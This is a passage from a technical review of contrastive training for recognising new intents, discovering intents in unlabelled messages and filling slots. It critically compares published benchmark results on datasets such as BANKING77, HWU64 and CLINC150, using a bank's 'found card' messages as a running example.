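A regulariser is an extra loss that restrains what the main loss does to the encoder. The contrastive regulariser is SimCSE's dropout loss, applied to the same CLINC150 messages at a temperature of 0.05. The correlation regulariser uses no pairs at all. It is

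L = ‖Σ − I‖

where Σ holds the correlations between the 768 numbers in an embedding, measured over a batch, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Minimising L makes the numbers vary independently of one another.

On BANKING77, the best version was 28.1 points more accurate than frozen BERT. Cross-entropy training accounted for 23.3 of those points, or 83 per cent. Adding the contrastive regulariser gave another 3.1 points, and then adding the correlation regulariser gave 1.8. When the correlation regulariser was added first, it gave 3.6 points and the contrastive one gave 1.3. The contrastive regulariser therefore added between 1.3 and 3.1 points, depending on whether the correlation regulariser was already in use. This gain is small but probably real, because repeated runs differed by only about half a point. With ten examples per intent, the contrastive regulariser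 raised accuracy from 92.4 to 93.7 per cent.

Training on labels also contributes less than the comparison with frozen BERT suggests. Whitening, which uses no labels, raised frozen BERT's accuracy by 15.9 points, more than half of the total gain. Cross-entropy training added only 7.4 points over whitened BERT. With RoBERTa and ten examples per intent, the trained encoder scored 92.7 per cent, slightly below the whitened frozen encoder's 93.0. Training RoBERTa improved on the whitened encoder only with the regularisers, which together raised its accuracy to 95.9 per cent.

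Other simple methods give much of the same gain as the contrastive regulariser. Whitening the encoder after cross-entropy training gave 82.5 per cent on BANKING77, one point less than the contrastive regulariser. Batch normalisation, which rescales each number in the embedding to have the same variance across a batch, gave 82.4. Adding it to both regularisers gained only 0.4 points more, so these methods probably correct the same problem, which is that a few directions dominate the embeddings after cross-entropy training. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not match the regularisers at any strength Zhang and colleagues tried, so the gain is more than the usual benefit of limiting overfitting.

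### Isotropy and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to isotropy. On BANKING77, fine-tuning lowered the isotropy of BERT's embeddings from 0.96 to 0.71. The contrastive regulariser raised it to 0.77 and the correlation regulariser to 0.79.

However, isotropy alone does not predict accuracy well. Frozen BERT had the lowest accuracy but the highest isotropy, partly because this measure does not detect that its embeddings lie in a narrow cone. On HWU64, the correlation regulariser gave more isotropic embeddings than the contrastive one (0.80 against 0.75) but slightly lower accuracy.

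When Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the weight of the correlation regulariser, accuracy was highest at moderate isotropy. They describe this as a trade-off between learning to detect intents and keeping the representation space isotropic. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that image representations with moderate spread within classes transferred best. A developer can choose the regulariser's weight using validation intents, as Zhang and colleagues did, since the isotropy score doesn't show how much isotropy is best.

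The order of training also matters. In a pilot experiment, training an encoder with the dropout contrastive loss (SimCSE) alone after it had finished cross-entropy training raised isotropy but markedly lowered accuracy on both BANKING77 and HWU64. The same loss had helped when used alongside cross-entropy. Without a classification loss to hold messages of the same intent together, it probably breaks up the clusters that the earlier training built. A bank that already has a fine-tuned intent encoder therefore has little reason to expect that further training with SimCSE alone would improve it.

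### How new are the intents in HWU64?

Zhang and colleagues removed the two training domains closest to BANKING77, but they did not remove those closest to HWU64. HWU64's requests to a home robot have much in common with CLINC150's "home" and "utility" domains, which were both in the training data. *ConvFiT* (Vulić, Su and colleagues, 2021) lists alarms, calendars, news and restaurant booking among the domains that HWU64 and CLINC150 cover. If the encoder was trained on requests to set an alarm, an alarm request from HWU64 tests how well it handles new wording more than how well it handles a new class.

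The scores fit this explanation. With two examples per intent, cross-entropy training beat whitened BERT by 7.4 points on BANKING77, 11.4 on HINT3 and 14.6 on HWU64. Whitening the trained encoder lowered accuracy only on HWU64, which would make sense if training had strengthened the directions needed to classify HWU64 intents. The datasets differ in other ways too. HWU64 has 21 domains, so five randomly chosen intents will often come from different domains and be easy to tell apart. A cleaner test would score only the HWU64 intents that have no counterpart in the training data.

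Gains from the contrastive regulariser follow the opposite order, at 3.1 points on BANKING77, 2.2 on HINT3 and 0.9 on HWU64. The order is the same for RoBERTa, with gains of 3.3, 2.9 and 1.2. We would expect this if the regulariser preserves details that cross-entropy training would discard, because those details matter most for intents unlike the training ones. Three datasets are too few to establish the pattern, but if it holds, tests on HWU64 overstate the value of labels for new classes and understate the value of the contrastive regulariser.

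### Methods built around contrast

In three well-known methods, contrastive training is central instead of an addition to cross-entropy. Zhang, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Intent Detection via Contrastive Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, introduced CPFT. ConvFiT is the method of Vulić and colleagues, and SetFit comes from Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*. All three are few-shot methods, but none of their main tests holds out any classes, because each method fine-tunes the encoder on labelled examples of every class in the test:

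| | Before the labelled examples | Labelled examples per test class |
|---|---|---|
| CPFT | Contrastive training on unlabelled text from six intent datasets, including the test datasets | 5 or 10 |
| ConvFiT | Contrastive training on Reddit messages and replies | 10, 30 or all |
| SetFit | None, but the encoder has already trained on paraphrases | 8 or 64 |

If the bank used one of these methods for found cards, it would label a few messages about them and retrain the encoder on those messages. That may be sensible, but found cards would then be a known class.

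CPFT's first stage pairs each message with a copy that has a tenth of its tokens masked. The other messages in the batch are negatives, and the encoder also learns to fill in masked words. The second stage trains on the labelled examples with both SupCon and cross-entropy. On BANKING77, with five examples per intent and all 77 intents as options, CPFT scored 80.9 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for RoBERTa fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier.

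The first stage used 80,782 messages, including training messages from all three test datasets, so at that point the test intents were unlabelled new classes. To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the first stage without HWU64 and tested on HWU64:

| Gain from the first stage on HWU64 | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| HWU64 messages included | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| HWU64 messages left out | 2.0 | 1.2 |

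About two-thirds of the gain therefore depended on unlabelled messages from the test dataset. The remaining two points may also come partly from CLINC150, which stayed in the training data and covers similar domains.

SupCon contributed less than the first stage. With five examples per intent, removing it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on BANKING77, 1.1 on HWU64 and 0.6 on CLINC150. With ten, removing it lowered accuracy by less than one point on each. SupCon was also sensitive to its settings, and accuracy dropped sharply when a temperature of 0.05 was combined with a higher loss weight. The IntentBERT regulariser worked well at the same temperature, but with far more labelled training messages.

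### Contrast without labels on strictly new intents

The 2022 study contains a better test of CPFT's first stage. Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same CLINC150 domains as IntentBERT, without using the labels, then froze the encoder and tested it on the other datasets. This shows what contrastive training can do for new intents with neither their labels nor their text. The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa with ten examples per intent:

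| | BANKING77 | HINT3 | HWU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen and whitened | 93.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| CPFT's first stage, no labels | 93.9 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| Cross-entropy with labels | 92.7 | 89.0 | 94.5 |
| Cross-entropy with contrastive regulariser | 94.4 | 91.7 | 95.4 |

Training without labels outperformed training with them by 1.2 points on BANKING77 and 3.5 points on HINT3. It did worse on HWU64, where the labelled intents are close to the test intents. These results are the study's most favourable for contrastive training, and they again suggest that labels help less as the new intents become less similar to the labelled ones.

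The result was weaker with BERT. On BANKING77 with two examples per intent, CPFT's first stage scored 72.1 per cent, slightly below whitening alone and eight points below cross-entropy training. The first stage also includes the masked-word task, so some of its gain may come from adapting to short requests rather than from contrastive training. Running the masked-word task alone on the same messages would show whether it does.

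### What ConvFiT and SetFit add

ConvFiT starts with broad contrastive training, which teaches the encoder to match Reddit messages with their replies, using 2 per cent of a collection of more than 700 million pairs. It then trains contrastively on pairs of labelled messages and classifies messages by nearest neighbour.

With RoBERTa and ten examples per intent, a small neural classifier on the frozen first-stage encoder scored 83.1 per cent on BANKING77. The second stage raised the score to 87.4 per cent. It also added 4.2 points on HWU64 and 1.9 on CLINC150. With all the training data, the gain on BANKING77 was less than one point.

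This comparison mixes the effect of contrast with that of fine-tuning, because the second stage fine-tunes the encoder and the baseline leaves it frozen. A fine-tuned baseline from the CPFT study allows a rough correction. In that study, RoBERTa fine-tuned as an ordinary classifier scored 84.3 per cent on BANKING77 with ten examples per intent, while ConvFiT's second stage without the Reddit training scored 85.8. The gap is 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 on CLINC150 and 1.9 on HWU64. These gaps are approximate because the two studies may have drawn different labelled examples, but they are close to the gains from contrast in the IntentBERT experiments.

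Vulić and colleagues also used the silhouette coefficient to measure how tightly messages cluster. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when messages are much closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. For BANKING77 test messages, the coefficient was 0.07 with plain RoBERTa, 0.19 after the Reddit stage and 0.70 after training on all the labelled messages. Only the rise from 0.07 to 0.19 is evidence about unseen intents, because the Reddit stage used no BANKING77 messages. The much larger rise to 0.70 shows that new messages join clusters the encoder had learned for known intents.

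In another experiment, they trained the encoder with ten examples per intent and then added more labelled examples for the nearest-neighbour search only. This raised accuracy without retraining, but by less than when the encoder also trained on the extra examples. The bank could add an intent for found cards in the same way, by storing a few labelled messages without retraining the encoder. However, all the added examples belonged to intents the encoder had already trained on, so the experiment does not show how well this works for a new intent.

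SetFit gets more training examples from a few labelled texts by pairing them. For each class, it draws 20 pairs of texts with the same label and 20 with different labels. The bank's three intents, with eight messages each, would give 120 pairs from 24 messages. SetFit fine-tunes the embedding model on these pairs, then trains a logistic regression to predict the classes from the embeddings.

With eight examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3 across five datasets, mostly of sentiment and emotion, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large averaged 43.0. With 64 examples per class, the averages were 75.3 and 69.7. SetFit's encoder was about a third of the size, but unlike RoBERTa-Large, it had already been trained on paraphrases to compare sentences. Tunstall and colleagues would have needed to test logistic regression on the same paraphrase encoder without fine-tuning to isolate the effect of the contrastive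 fine-tuning.

That baseline could be strong. In tests by Mesgar and colleagues, frozen SimCSE beat fine-tuned BERT by about 26 points on new intents. *Supervised Clustering Loss for Clustering-Friendly Sentence Embeddings* (Barnabò, Uva and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning improved the grouping of unseen intents far more for plain BERT than for encoders already trained on sentence similarity. SetFit's 19-point advantage is therefore good evidence that the whole method works, but only weak evidence that its contrastive step helps.

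### Familiar classes in new words

Some experiments that sound like tests of new classes keep the same classes and change only the text. Gunel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on 67,000 labelled extracts from film reviews, with and without SupCon. They then fine-tuned each version on 20 positive and 20 negative reviews from Amazon or Yelp. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was 90.3 per cent with SupCon and 87.4 per cent without, a gain of 2.9 points. On Yelp reviews, it was 91.2 per cent with SupCon and 90.8 per cent without, a gain of 0.4 points.

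The classes were "positive" and "negative" throughout, so the experiment tests known classes in a new domain. It used SupCon in both rounds of training, so the gain may come from the second round rather than from better transfer of what the encoder learned on films.

The 2.9-point gain is uncertain even as evidence about new domains, because the standard deviation without SupCon was 6.4 points. In their few-shot tests, Gunel and colleagues average the best three of ten runs, chosen by validation accuracy. Two runs at 91.1 per cent and one at 80.0 would produce the reported average and standard deviation, and the whole gain would then come from avoiding one bad run. SupCon's more convincing benefit is that results vary less between runs. It cut the standard deviation from 6.4 to 0.6 points on Amazon and from 2.2 to 0.4 on Yelp.

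A recent telecoms study has larger gains but the same limitation. In *Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking*, Tageldien, Selim and Sboui (2026) built a system that sorts instructions for managing a mobile network into five routes, such as configuration and performance monitoring, which divide into 22 more specific branches. They fine-tuned a sentence encoder with a form of InfoNCE, using pairs of instructions from the same branch as positives. The system gives a new instruction the route and branch of the most similar stored example.

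They tested the system on 200 instructions that they call out-of-distribution:

| | Correct route | Correct route and branch |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 93.0 | 86.0 |
| Same encoder without fine-tuning | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 60.0 | 46.5 |

The training data included all five routes and all 22 branches. The test instructions were new requests and rewordings within those branches, so they were new examples of known classes. The system can return only a stored route and branch or "not found", so it could not have named a new branch.

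The 51-point gain in route accuracy may also overstate the benefit for known classes. The system returns "not found" when the best similarity is below a cut-off, and it did so more often with the encoders that had no fine-tuning. Contrastive training changes the range of similarities, so a cut-off that suits one encoder can be too strict for another. Scoring the nearest stored example without a cut-off would remove this problem.

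On a separate set of 200 "in-distribution" instructions, the fine-tuned encoder chose the right route 99.0 per cent of the time. These instructions were probably in the fine-tuning data. Tageldien and colleagues wrote 1,100 instructions, 50 for each of 22 branches, and set 200 aside for this test. But they report 53,900 training pairs, which is the number of ordered same-branch pairs in all 1,100 instructions (22 × 50 × 49). The out-of-distribution instructions were written separately, so this overlap would not affect the 93 per cent accuracy on them.

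### New classes known only by name

The bank might want to recognise found-card messages before anyone has labelled one, using only the class name "found card". It would need one text encoder for messages and another for class names, trained so that each message's embedding is close to the embedding of its class name. The read-out computes the dot product of the message's embedding with each class name's embedding and picks the class with the highest value.

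In *Contrastive Training Improves Zero-Shot Classification of Semi-structured Documents*, Khalifa, Vyas and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on 400,000 scanned documents of 16 types, such as letters, forms and advertisements. They made four splits, each with eight types for training, four for validation and four for testing, so that each type was used for testing once. One encoder encoded the document's text and the position of each word on the page, and an ordinary BERT encoded the names of the types.

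Before any fine-tuning, the researchers trained both encoders contrastively on 800,000 other unlabelled documents. They cut a random run of words, about 20 on average, from each document and treated it as the document's name. The encoders learned to match each document with its own extract rather than with extracts from other documents in the batch. The researchers then fine-tuned some models on the eight known types and their real names, using either a contrastive loss or cross-entropy.

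The table gives macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each type, then averages the results across types. Guessing at random among four equally common types would score about 25.

| | No fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without contrastive pre-training | 20.5 | 28.8 | 28.3 |
| With contrastive pre-training | 39.6 | 36.7 | 37.2 |

Broad contrastive training without labels improved results by 19 points without fine-tuning and by 8 to 9 points with it. The choice of loss for fine-tuning on the known types made almost no difference, possibly because with so few types the contrastive loss also pushes documents away from the correct type name. In a batch of 40 documents from eight types, each document shares its type with about five others, and the loss treats their identical type names as negatives.

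Fine-tuning on known types helped the encoders without contrastive pre-training, but only from below chance to slightly above it. It lowered the average score of the contrastively pre-trained encoders. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model specialises in the training types. The averages in the table include the validation types, which they used to choose the best round of training. On the test types alone, the drop with contrastive fine-tuning is slightly larger, from 39.7 to 36.4.

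The four splits differ widely:

| Macro F1 on test types | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 | Split 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive pre-training only | 21.3 | 61.4 | 24.6 | 51.6 |
| Then contrastive fine-tuning on known types | 25.8 | 44.4 | 30.4 | 45.1 |

Fine-tuning raised the score in the two splits where the pre-trained encoders were no better than chance, and lowered it in the two where they already worked well. With only four splits from one dataset, some of this could be luck, since unusually high and low scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement. But the 17-point drop in the second split is large. A developer who tested only the first or third split would have concluded that fine-tuning on known types helps.

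## Does it help to find new intents in unlabelled text?

Before the bank can name or label the intent behind found-card messages, someone has to notice that customers are sending them. New intent discovery is the task of finding such requests in a message log. The developer has some labelled messages from known intents and many more unlabelled messages from both known and new intents. The aim is to cluster the unlabelled messages, ideally with one cluster per intent. In the unsupervised version, none of the bank's messages have labels.

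Contrastive training improves these clusters, by 8 to 15 points of accuracy in the best-known experiment. But the training text includes unlabelled messages from the new intents, so this gain doesn't measure generalisation to unseen classes.

### How neighbours become positives

That experiment is the 2022 work on intent discovery by Zhang and colleagues. Their method, MTP-CLNN, combines multi-task pre-training with contrastive learning on nearest neighbours. The unsupervised version works as follows:

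1. Train BERT to classify 120 intents from CLINC150, leaving out banking and credit cards, and to fill in hidden words in the target dataset's messages. This first stage uses no contrastive loss.
2. Compute an embedding for every unlabelled message and list its K nearest neighbours, repeating this every five passes through the data.
3. Pair each message in a batch with one neighbour drawn from its list, replace about a quarter of the tokens in both at random, and apply a loss of the same form as SupCon.
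4. Run k-means on the finished embeddings, using the true number of intents.

If another message in the batch is on the anchor's list, that message and the neighbour drawn for it also count as positives. Everything else in the batch is a negative.

If each message's only positive were an altered copy of itself, many of its negatives would be false negatives, meaning messages with the same intent. StackOverflow titles have 20 tags, so in a batch of 128, about six of the other 127 titles share a given title's tag, and these are often the most similar to it. At MTP-CLNN's temperature of 0.07, the loss pushes away a title with similarity 0.7 over a thousand times as strongly as one with similarity 0.2. It would therefore push most strongly to separate titles that k-means is supposed to group together. Counting neighbours as positives removes some of these false negatives.

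The neighbour lists don't have to be very accurate. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting K to half the average number of training messages per intent, which is about 60 for BANKING77. With K at 200, the contrastive stage still improved on the first stage alone. An average BANKING77 intent has 117 training messages, so at least two-fifths of the neighbours listed for a message in an intent of that size must have belonged to other intents.

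### Where the accuracy comes from

The table gives clustering accuracy without any labels from the target dataset. The third dataset, M-CID, has 1,745 questions about Covid-19 under 16 intents. GloVe is an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

| | BANKING77 | StackOverflow | M-CID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with k-means | 16.3 | 13.9 | 33.8 |
| GloVe with k-means | 27.9 | 24.3 | 47.0 |
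| First stage of MTP-CLNN | 58.0 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Both stages | 65.9 | 81.4 | 79.1 |

MTP-CLNN beat plain BERT by 50 points on BANKING77 and 68 on StackOverflow. The contrastive stage contributed 8 points (16 per cent of the gain) on BANKING77 and 15 (23 per cent) on StackOverflow. The rest came from the first stage, which trained the model on another dataset's labels and the target dataset's text.

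Plain BERT is also a very weak baseline, since even GloVe did better on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues report 55.7 per cent on BANKING77 for k-means with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to compare whole sentences. Over that baseline, the first stage of MTP-CLNN gains about two points and both stages together gain ten.

Singhal and colleagues also list a score of 29.6 for plain BERT on BANKING77, but this row is probably mislabelled. *A Diffusion Weighted Graph Framework for New Intent Discovery* (Shi, An and colleagues, 2023) gives the same accuracy, NMI and ARI for GloVe on CLINC150, so at least one of the two tables contains an error. The 29.6 probably belongs to GloVe, because it is close to the GloVe score in the table above.

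The contrastive stage needs reasonable neighbours to start from. Zhang and colleagues removed each half of the first stage in turn, then ran the contrastive stage as usual. The table gives the adjusted Rand index, multiplied by 100:

| First stage | BANKING77 | StackOverflow | M-CID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 labels only | 44.6 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| Hidden words in target text only | 47.8 | 68.8 | 53.3 |
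| Both | 55.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |

The CLINC150 labels did not help on StackOverflow, probably because requests to a digital assistant have little in common with programming questions. Without the hidden-word task, the contrastive stage started from poor neighbours and did not make up for them.

The gain from the contrastive stage also depends on how the messages are altered. On BANKING77, Zhang and colleagues got an index of 47.3 with the first stage alone. Adding the contrastive stage raised it to 55.8 with random token replacement, but only to 49.7 when they shuffled the word order.

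### The new intents are in the training text

Both stages of MTP-CLNN train on unlabelled messages from the new intents. BANKING77's 9,003 training messages cover all 77 intents, and the 3,080 test messages cover the same ones. The scores therefore do not show that contrastive training on known intents produces good embeddings for intents absent from training.

Training on unlabelled examples of new classes is inherent in category discovery. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025), a survey mostly of work on images, distinguishes two basic versions of the task. In novel category discovery, all the unlabelled examples come from new classes. In generalised category discovery, they come from both known and new classes, as in the bank's logs. The survey contrasts both versions with zero-shot learning, in which the model must recognise new classes without having trained on any of their examples.

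A bank searching last month's logs can sensibly train on them, but it can't assume that the same encoder will also group requests that first appear next month. To test that, a researcher would have to remove every message with the new intents from both training stages, then cluster those messages with the finished encoder. Reusing the existing first-stage encoder would not be enough, because it has already trained on those messages in the hidden-word task.

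The supervised clustering study by Barnabò and colleagues comes closer to such a test. It found that plain BERT gains far more than encoders already trained on sentence similarity. If the same holds for MTP-CLNN, its large gains would shrink with a better starting encoder, even with the new intents still included in training.

### More known intents, higher scores

In the semi-supervised version, some intents have labels. Researchers vary the known class ratio, usually between 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and label about a tenth of the messages in each known intent. MTP-CLNN uses these labels in both stages, and its accuracy rises with the ratio:

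| Known class ratio | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, first stage | 58.0 | 62.8 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| BANKING77, both stages | 65.9 | 71.4 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| StackOverflow, first stage | 66.2 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| StackOverflow, both stages | 81.4 | 83.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

The contrastive stage helps less when more intents have labels. On StackOverflow, its gain falls from 15 points with no labels to 4 points when three-quarters of the intents have labels. On BANKING77, it falls from about 8 or 9 points to between 5 and 6.

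The overall score covers both known and new intents, so it can rise as the share of known intents grows, even if their labels don't make new intents easier to find. Suppose a method always gets 90 per cent of known-intent messages and 50 per cent of new-intent messages right, and every intent has the same number of test messages. Its overall accuracy would be 60, 70 and 80 per cent at the three ratios, with no improvement on new intents. The rise on BANKING77, from 71.4 to 79.7, is smaller than that, so it does not necessarily mean that accuracy on new intents improved.

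Labels from another dataset can partly replace labels from BANKING77. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) reran MTP-CLNN without CLINC150 in *A Clustering Framework for Unsupervised and Semi-supervised New Intent Discovery*. Accuracy on BANKING77 was 65.1, 71.0 and 77.2 per cent at the three ratios, 6.4, 4.3 and 2.5 points below the original results. The CLINC150 labels seem to matter most when BANKING77 has few labels of its own.

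### What the contrastive loss adds in later methods

The same 2023 study introduced USNID, a method that replaces lists of neighbours with cluster numbers. It first trains with a contrastive loss on altered copies of each message. It then runs k-means and uses the cluster numbers as class labels for training with both cross-entropy and SupCon. Clustering and training on these labels alternate until the clusters settle. To keep the labels usable between rounds, each run of k-means starts from the previous run's centres, so cluster 12 in one round usually remains cluster 12 in the next.

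When neither method uses CLINC150 labels, USNID is only slightly more accurate than MTP-CLNN, leading by 0.8 to 2.3 points on BANKING77. Its advantage is clearer when the number of intents is unknown. USNID can estimate the number by starting with too many clusters and counting those of at least average size. Without labels, this gave 74 intents for BANKING77, which has 77, and about 138 for CLINC150, which has 150. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately set the number of clusters too high, MTP-CLNN's scores fell sharply, while USNID's changed little.

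Zhang and colleagues also tested USNID without its contrastive pre-training. The table shows how many points of accuracy this cost:

| Known class ratio | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| CLINC150 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| StackOverflow | 37.4 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

The large drops without labels overstate the benefit of the contrastive loss, because removing it there leaves no pre-training at all. Pre-training the model to fill in hidden words might have recovered some of the difference. With labels, cross-entropy pre-training remains, so the drops of 1 to 5 points are a better estimate of the benefit. A separate SupCon loss on the labelled messages, applied before each round of clustering, added another 1 to 4 points.

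Cross-entropy on the cluster numbers also mattered. Removing it from the unsupervised version while keeping SupCon lowered accuracy from 69.3 to 39.5 per cent on StackOverflow, but by only 4.5 points on BANKING77.

Shi and colleagues kept the neighbour approach but chose the positives more carefully. Their method considers a short list of neighbours for each message, along with the neighbours of those neighbours, and gives a candidate more weight if several routes lead to it. "I found my card" and "the missing card has turned up" might therefore become a positive pair through a third message that resembles both. With 75 per cent of the classes known, accuracy on BANKING77 was 79.4 per cent, compared with 76.8 for MTP-CLNN without outside labels. The gains were 1.0 point on StackOverflow and 3.3 on CLINC150.

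When Shi and colleagues removed the contrastive part of their method, accuracy on BANKING77 fell by 46 points to 33.1 per cent. The drop probably overstates what the contrastive part contributes, because 33.1 per cent is suspiciously low. In the USNID study, running k-means after pre-training reached 67.3 per cent with the same share of known intents. That pre-training included a contrastive loss, but the loss adds only a few points at this ratio. The low score more likely arises because the other training loss in Shi and colleagues' method, which sharpens its own cluster assignments, damages the embeddings when nothing counteracts it. The full method's 2.6-point gain over MTP-CLNN is a fairer measure of what the better choice of positives achieves, although it also reflects that other loss and a smoothing step before k-means.

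INTENDD, from Singhal and colleagues, uses shared phrases to choose positives. It finds phrases that are unusually common in the target dataset, links messages that share them, and divides the resulting network into communities. SupCon then treats each community as a class. This could group the bank's messages wrongly, because "I found my lost card" shares the phrase "lost card" with the messages that are most important to separate it from.

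Without labels, INTENDD scored 58.7 per cent on BANKING77 and 63.9 per cent on CLINC150, about three points higher on each than Sentence-BERT with k-means. Its final grouping uses both the embeddings and, again, the shared phrases, and Singhal and colleagues credit the gain to this combination. They did not test discovery without the contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, comes from that loss.

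### Rare intents

New intents are often rare, because a request that customers made every day would probably already be on the bank's list. MTP-CLNN and USNID were designed and first tested without this problem in mind. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Real-world Scenario*, built uneven versions of the standard datasets in which the largest intent has three, five or ten times as many training messages as the smallest. The test sets stayed balanced, so rare intents counted as much as common ones. The table gives accuracy on BANKING77 at a known class ratio of 75 per cent, without CLINC150 labels:

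| Largest intent relative to smallest | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTP-CLNN | 77.2 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 62.6 |
| USNID | 79.9 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 63.2 |
| ImbaNID | 81.1 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 66.6 |

Their own method, ImbaNID, also trains on guessed labels, but assigns them with a mild preference for classes of equal size, which stops common intents from absorbing rare ones. It then trains with cross-entropy and two contrastive losses. One brings together messages that share a reliable guessed label, and the other brings each message closer to an altered copy of itself.

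All three methods scored 14 to 17 points lower on the most uneven version of BANKING77 than on the even one. Part of this drop may come from having less text, because the uneven datasets were made by removing messages, which left BANKING77 with 5,041 training messages instead of 9,003. Testing the methods on an even dataset cut to the same size would show how much of the drop comes from imbalance.

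The contrastive losses made a modest difference overall. With the most uneven data, removing either one lowered scores by about two points on BANKING77 and by between half a point and two points on CLINC150. But the loss based on guessed labels mattered more for rare intents. Without it, accuracy on the rarest 30 per cent of BANKING77 intents fell from 65.9 to 58.7 per cent, while accuracy on the others fell by less than half a point.

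How ImbaNID assigns labels mattered far more. When Zhang and colleagues let the model's own predictions determine the class sizes, accuracy on the rarest BANKING77 intents dropped to 26.2 per cent. Contrastive training can tighten the groups it is given, but it can't separate a rare intent from a common one once the guessed labels have merged them.

### Positives chosen by a large language model

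Newer methods use a large language model to pick out messages that belong together. *GLEAN* (Zou, Singh and colleagues, 2025) first clusters the messages and finds those that fit no cluster clearly. For each of these, it gives GPT-4o mini candidates from the nearest clusters, and the model picks the most similar one as the positive in a contrastive loss. For the other messages, the positive is a random neighbour, as in MTP-CLNN. The language model also writes a name and description for each cluster and matches each unclear message to one of them. A second contrastive loss pulls the message towards that description.

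Zou and colleagues checked how often the chosen positive for an unclear message had the right intent:

| | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest candidate by embedding | 27.3 | 37.7 | 24.3 |
| Language model, simple prompt | 33.7 | 51.0 | 42.3 |
| Language model, with examples and filtering | 46.6 | 56.2 | 56.3 |

For the hardest messages, about 70 per cent of the positives selected using the embedding are wrong. Even with the best use of the language model, almost half are wrong, but this is still a large improvement in the positives used for the contrastive loss.

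At a known class ratio of 25 per cent, GLEAN reached 77.0 per cent on BANKING77 and 84.1 per cent on StackOverflow. Zou and colleagues list MTP-CLNN at 65.1 and 74.7, but those are scores without CLINC150 labels. The original MTP-CLNN results were 71.4 and 83.8, so GLEAN may lead by about six points on BANKING77 and almost nothing on StackOverflow.

A comparison with Loop is more informative. Loop is an earlier method that uses a language model only to judge how similar messages are, and it scored 71.4 per cent on BANKING77, 5.6 points below GLEAN. That gap reflects GLEAN's cluster descriptions and more careful prompting, so it is not evidence that contrastive training itself helps.

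A language model cannot make up for a poorly trained initial encoder. With only 5 per cent of classes known, GLEAN scored 30.9 per cent on BANKING77 and 22.3 on StackOverflow, while USNID scored 54.8 and 69.3 with no labels. GLEAN first trains its encoder with cross-entropy on the known classes and the hidden-word task. On StackOverflow, 5 per cent of the 20 tags is a single tag, from which a classifier can't learn any distinctions. USNID's contrastive pre-training needs no labels, which may be why it does better here. On CLINC150, however, GLEAN scored 88.2 even with 5 per cent of classes known, against 75.9 for USNID without labels.

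Other recent work uses the language model to improve the clustering itself. In *NILC*, Wang, Yang and Lin (2025) have a language model summarise about ten messages from each cluster, and use the summary's embedding as a second centre for that cluster. The language model also rewrites short or ambiguous messages to make them easier to place. These steps can improve a grouping without further contrastive training. Wang and colleagues also found that most earlier methods guided by language models did worse than USNID. This conflicts with the results of Zou and colleagues, where GLEAN, Loop and a third such method all beat USNID at ratios of 25 and 50 per cent.

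The two approaches can also be combined. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* describes a 2026 method for video dialogues that begins with contrastive pre-training. A language model then compares each cluster with its nearest neighbour and writes a phrase that distinguishes them. The method uses these phrases to spread guessed labels from typical examples to similar ones, and trains on the most confident labels with a supervised contrastive loss. For the bank, this comparison might produce the phrases "report a lost card" and "reactivate a found card", provided that the first clustering had already separated the two kinds of message.

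## Does it work for words and phrases?

Contrastive training can help a model recognise new types of word or phrase, but the evidence is thinner than for intents. The largest gain comes from CONTaiNER, which represents each word as a bell-shaped distribution. Later methods scored higher without a contrastive loss, and adding one to the best of them made it slightly worse. A study of slots reports gains on new intents, but at least half of the slot types in its test data also appear in its training data.

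### Labels for tokens

Slot filling means finding the phrases in a request that give its details and naming the type of each. If a customer writes "I lost my card in New York on Tuesday", the bank's assistant should mark "New York" as a city and "Tuesday" as a date. Named entity recognition does the same for names in any text, with types such as person, company or album. A program that does either job, called a tagger, usually gives every token a label. In the customer's message, "New" begins a city, "York" continues it, "Tuesday" begins a date, and the other words get the label O, for "other".

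The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the tagger's phrases that are right) with recall R (the share of the true phrases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A phrase counts as correct only if its type and both its ends are right. A tagger that marks only "York" in "New York" as a city gets no credit, and the mistake lowers both precision and recall.

Whether a word belongs to any type can depend on its context. Siddique, Jamour and Hristidis (2021) point out in *Linguistically-Enriched and Context-Aware Zero-shot Slot Filling* that "book" and "table" can be slot values in online shopping but not in restaurant booking. Slot values also need not look like names. Nguyen and colleagues give examples such as "close by", "most expensive" and "strauss is playing today", a film title that looks like an ordinary clause.

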